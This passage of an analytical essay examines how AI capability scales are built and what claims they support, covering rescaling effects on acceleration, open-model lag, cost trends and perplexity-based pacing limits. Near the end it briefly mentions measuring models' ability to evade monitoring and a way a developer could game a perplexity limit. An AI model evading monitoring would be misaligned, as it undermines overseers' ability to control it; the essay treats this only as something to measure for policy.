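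The correlation was 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but only 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues argue that this difference shows sensitivity to cultural distance rather than random brittleness. They may be right, but that sensitivity is a serious weakness in a method for estimating the abilities of the whole world's population. The worldwide estimates also varied between language models. On ICAR, DeepSeek-V3.1's estimates differed from the rates in the sample by an average of 17 points, and Grok 3's by 34.

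Romero and colleagues used these estimates to calculate the average difficulty of the questions at each ADeLe level, then fitted a straight line for each scale. The slope of each line gives that scale's base, which would be 10 for every scale if the tenfold rule were right.

| Scale | How much rarer success becomes per level | From level 1 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task | 32 times | About 1,000,000 times |
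| Attention | 17 times | About 87,000 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 times | About 670 times |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 times | About 9 times |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 times | About 2.5 times |

Under the tenfold rule, every figure in the last column would be 10,000. A written description and a human success rate are two ways to measure the same level, and they disagree, as the mercury and water thermometers do. A difference of four levels in quantitative reasoning seems to matter less than a difference of one level in attention.

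These bases are too rough to use as corrections. School tests rarely include questions that only one student in 10,000 can answer, so the highly rated questions in this data were probably unusually easy for their level, which would make some bases too low. Changing the base also stretches a whole scale without evening out its steps. The line justifies equal steps only if the averages lie close to it. They did for abstraction, where the line explained 98% of the variation, but not for comprehension, where it explained 43%.

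If somebody obtained good worldwide figures, equal steps on the scale would represent equal ratios of human success. This meaning is definite and would survive some changes in the population. If enough babies were born to halve the success rate on every question, every level would rise by 0.3 (with a base of 10), and the gaps between levels would stay the same. Better schooling would change the gaps, because it would make some questions easier but not others.

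The quantity in equal steps would still be rarity among people. IQ also starts from people's ranks, but it spaces them differently:

| Share of people who succeed | Level with a base of 10 | IQ that the same share of people exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 119 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 135 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 146 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 156 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 164 |

The step from level 1 to level 2 covers 16 IQ points, and the step from level 4 to level 5 covers 8. Both scales fit the same facts about who can do what. Preferring one as a scale of ability would require evidence from outside the ranking, which a larger or more representative sample of people would not provide.

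Anchoring a scale to people also assumes that the same questions are hard for models. Romero and colleagues cite earlier work in which both humans and AI did worse as simple tasks, such as addition and anagrams, got harder. But on Kelly and colleagues' questions, the types that people found harder tended to be easier for models. A level can therefore accurately describe how rare a skill is among people but be a poor guide to how hard it is for a model to acquire. Equal steps on the scale would then not be equal steps for AI, even though the scale would keep its meaning for humans.

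### Levels described in words

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which cover nine areas, including language, problem solving, creativity and vision. Each area has five levels, and a paragraph describes what a system at each level can do. The OECD does not try to set the distances between levels. At level 1 in language, a system matches keywords, as in a simple web search. At level 2 it produces grammatical sentences, and at level 3 it reliably interprets and expresses meaning. Level 5 includes a grasp of humour and the ability to learn any language quickly from a small amount of data.

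Each level of the creativity scale adds a different kind of requirement. A system's products must be valuable at level 1, novel at level 2 and surprising at level 3, while the higher levels add intention and self-assessment. This resembles Michell's example of prison security, where the additions are higher walls and extra guards. There is no reason to expect the step from valuable to novel to equal the step from novel to surprising, and the OECD does not claim that it does.

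The five levels do not even reliably order systems by ability, because each level combines several abilities. The OECD puts both ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2 for social interaction, but this does not mean they are equally capable. ChatGPT has better social memory and solves social problems better, but it has no body and little social perception, while AIBO has a body and some basic perception. In problem solving, the OECD places language models at level 3 for handling problems in everyday language but nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they can solve. Giving them a single level would mean ignoring one of these ratings or choosing a level between them. Although the level descriptions are ranked, they can be used to rank two systems only when one system is at least as good as the other in every respect.

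Because the levels are not equal steps apart, an average of the nine levels would mean very little, and nobody can use them to work out whether progress is speeding up. Large improvements within level 3 would not change a model's rating, while a small one at the boundary would. The ratings also depend on expert judgement and go out of date quickly. Those for language and social interaction describe AI from the period of ChatGPT 4o, so they are no guide to current models.

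In return, a reader can tell what a level means without knowing which models or benchmarks went into it. A school deciding whether to use an AI tutor can look up whether the system is supposed to recognise that a student has lost interest, an ability described at level 4 of the social interaction scale. The description also shows what evidence would prove the rating wrong, so the school could check it by watching whether the tutor notices when students are bored.

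## What an ordering alone can support

Many claims about AI progress need only a ranking of the models, not equal steps between them. The table groups some common claims by what they require of the capability scale.

| Claim | What the scale has to establish |
|---|---|
| This model is better than that one | Order |
| This was the first model to pass that level | Order |
| Open models reached that level three months later | Order (the calendar supplies the months) |
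| This year's models are no better than last year's | Order |
| Models improved more this year than last year | Which of two gains is larger |
| Each doubling of computing power now brings a smaller gain | Which of two gains is larger |
| Models are improving twice as fast as before | Equal differences |
| This model is twice as capable | Equal differences and a true zero |

People who say that AI has "hit a wall" may mean that new models are no better than old ones or that progress has slowed. A single clearly better new model refutes the first claim but not the second, which is about the sizes of gains.

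An ordering can sometimes show which of two gains is larger. Epoch's index ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet below o1, o1 below GPT-5, and GPT-5 below Claude Fable 5.2. If that order is right, the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2 is larger than the gain from o1 to GPT-5, because the first gain includes the second. But an ordering alone can't show that progress is speeding up. That claim compares one year's gain with the next year's, and neither includes the other because the second starts where the first ends.

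### How slowing down can become speeding up

Suppose a company releases three models six months apart, and they score 50%, 70% and 86% on a benchmark. The gains are 20 points and then 16, so progress seems to be slowing. In log-odds, the scores are 0, 0.85 and 1.82, so the gains are 0.85 and then 0.97, and progress seems to be speeding up. The error rate falls by 40% and then by 53%, which also suggests acceleration.

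This can happen with any change of scale that isn't a straight line. Let x be a score that changes over time and let y = f(x) be the same score on a new scale, where f keeps the order. If one dash means a rate of change and two dashes mean the rate at which that rate changes, then

y″ = f′(x) × x″ + f″(x) × (x′)²

The first term has the same sign as the original acceleration because f′ is positive. The second term depends on how the new scale bends. If the scale bends the opposite way strongly enough, the second term outweighs the first, and acceleration becomes deceleration or the reverse.

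Any steadily rising trend can be made to accelerate or slow down by relabelling the levels of ability. If we label each level with the number of months that models took to reach it from some starting date, progress is a straight line by construction. Squaring the labels makes progress accelerate, and taking their square roots makes it slow down. An ordering gives no reason to reject any of these scales, although nobody would seriously propose them as scales of intelligence.

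Some features of a trend stay the same under any change of scale that preserves order. A fall remains a fall, a plateau remains a plateau, and the date when one company's models overtake another's doesn't change. An analyst can also check whether an acceleration appears on several reasonable scales. Successive scores of 20%, 30% and 45% show acceleration both in percentage points (10, then 15) and in log-odds (0.54, then 0.65), so the choice between those two scales can't explain it. A third scale might still show no acceleration, which is one reason the dispute over the acceleration of 2024 is hard to settle.

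### The growing gap between schoolchildren

Economists have had the same problem with children's test scores. In 2004, Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt used a US survey that followed about 21,000 children from the start of kindergarten in 1998. The average reading gap between black and white children grew from about 0.4 standard deviations at the start to just over 0.5 by the end of first grade. If the gap really grew, something about those two years of school might have caused it.

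Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang re-examined this growth in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013), using that survey and another that tested the children of women in a long-running study. They stretched and compressed the reading scores without changing the children's order, then recalculated how the gap changed up to third grade. Plausible changes of scale greatly reduced the early growth in the first survey and reversed it in the second. Bond and Lang concluded that scaling decisions probably produced all of the growth through first grade and some of the growth after that.

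Suppose, for example, that typical children in two groups score 20 and 30 when they start school, and 50 and 64 two years later. The gap grows from 10 points to 14. Taking natural logarithms of the same scores leaves every child's rank unchanged, but the gap then shrinks from 0.41 to 0.25.

The direction of a gap between two groups' averages can depend much less on the choice of scale than its growth does. If a larger share of one group passes at every possible pass mark, that group has the higher average on every scale that preserves the order of scores. If one group has larger shares of both very high and very low scorers, which group has the higher average can depend on the scale.

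In 2018, Bond and Lang tried giving the scores a unit from outside the test. They replaced each score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap was large but roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade. This scale has a clear meaning, but it measures expected education rather than reading ability.

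### Measuring a lag in days

The claim that open-weight AI models have fallen further behind closed ones is also about a growing gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days instead of points. For each open model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded its score.

On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the highest-scoring American open model, had 323 points, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Squaring every score would leave both lags unchanged because it would preserve the order of the scores.

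A lag in days is not a fixed amount of ability, however. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although its score had not changed. A three-month lag is also a larger difference in ability when closed models are improving quickly. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open models have been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind on its index. It compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Only that comparison requires a point to be worth the same in different parts of the index.

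Both forms require a trustworthy ordering. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers may have trained open models on the public questions, deliberately or not, or the private benchmarks may test skills that open models lack. In either case, changing the spacing of the scores would not remove the disagreement between the two lags. Raschka adds that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models, so his dates reflect what the public could use.

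Estimating a date between two releases would again make the result depend on the intervals between scores. Suppose the best closed model scores 300 in January and its successor scores 340 in July. In October, an open model scores 320. By Raschka's rule it is three months behind, because no closed model had matched it before July. An analyst might instead draw a straight line between the two closed models and conclude that the frontier passed 320 in April, which makes the lag six months. If the analyst first rescales the index so that its value doubles with every 10 points on the original scale, the same method gives a date in early February and a lag of nearly eight months. Raschka's rule is coarse, but it gives three months on both scales because it uses only the order of the scores.

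### The price of a fixed score

The price of reaching a given score is another measure of progress that doesn't require equal steps in ability. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

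A pass mark of 75% separates the same models on any scale that keeps their order, and costs in dollars can be compared as ratios because dollars have a true zero. Saying that it has become 13 times cheaper to reach 75% is therefore meaningful even if nobody knows how much ability that score represents, though it does not mean that AI has become 13 times better.

The figure is an average of different rates. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score fell 7 to 10 times a year on games and 16 to 19 times a year on mathematics. The cost fell fastest just after a model first reached the score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The overall rate therefore depends on which benchmarks and score levels an analyst includes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at 5 to 10 times a year and cited earlier estimates of 3.2 times on one mathematics benchmark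 and 24.5 times on another.

Treating the expensive old model and the cheap new one as equally good also relies on the benchmark. If the new model does unusually well on the kind of question in the benchmark and worse on everything else, the price of reaching a given score has fallen more than the price of the ability the score is meant to measure. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

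As with dates, estimating prices between observed scores requires more than an ordering. An analyst can find the cheapest model that scores at least 75% using only the order of the scores. But if one model scores 70% and another 80%, the analyst can't estimate the price of a 75% score without deciding how far it lies between them. Zhu also needed more than an ordering, because his price index adjusts for the quality of thousands of models instead of holding one score fixed. He had to estimate how much a given difference in ability was worth, which is why removing suspect benchmarks could change his estimate so much while leaving the ranking almost intact.

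Price trends also depend on what is being priced. Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer reasoning models used more tokens even as each token became cheaper. Roodman and Bye's figures are for the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so a buyer who always chooses the newest model may not see the same savings.

### Capability scores as policy limits

Governments and AI companies have begun to discuss "pacing". *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) defines this as choosing how fast AI development proceeds. A speed limit, such as ten index points a year, would need equal intervals, because otherwise the same limit could be strict in one part of the scale and loose in another. A rule against passing a certain level until safety research catches up needs only an ordering.

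Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a rule of the second kind in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He recommends comparing developers by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Companies would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so a loss limit of 2 bits would stop exactly the same models as a perplexity limit of 4.

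Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that companies measure it on the "raw" model, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some figures from his article, including scores on a capability index called AECI.

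| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, while an index limit of 145 would have done the opposite. Loss and the index rank these models in a different order, so no change of scale could make the two limits agree. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Setting a limit requires less of a scale than measuring a speed does, but the limit still fails if the ordering is wrong for its purpose.

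A company could also distort the ordering deliberately. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity if it never produced the letter Z. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support perplexity limits as part of a wider set of rules.

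A common limit also requires an ordering that covers different companies. According to oaoage, each company measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes of their trends are comparable, not the levels. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset. Without one, even comparing slopes assumes that an equal fall in loss is an equal improvement at each company.

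Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also uses OpenAI's figures to judge the speed of progress. He notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2, and he takes this as further evidence that progress is accelerating. If the measurements are sound, text prediction did improve faster, because bits are equal units of prediction error. But he reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. Inferring an acceleration in general capability would also require knowing how loss relates to capability.

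Kaplan proposes combining several measures, which by oaoage's account cover general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit on either of the first two needs only an ordering. The third is about speed, but researchers could measure it in time. If AI help lets a team finish in one month what would otherwise have taken two, the team is working twice as fast, whatever scale is used for capability.

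METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why the definition matters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved judged that the speed-up in capabilities on well-specified tasks was probably about twofold. This estimate requires only dates and an ordering if it means that Anthropic made the same gains in half the time, but it requires a scale with equal intervals if it means that the gains per month were twice as large. Outsiders can't easily check the figure under either reading because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

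If regulators space a series of limits evenly in loss, each step may not add a similar amount of danger. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which levels of perplexity. It would be safer to tie each limit to something a model can do, such as evading a particular monitoring system, even if the limits are then unevenly spaced.

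Limits on resources do not require a capability scale. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than a fixed share of their computing power to make models more capable, and that auditors verify how they use it. The paper estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Auditors could enforce the cap by measuring computing power, but the estimated delay depends on how much research would slow down with less of it.
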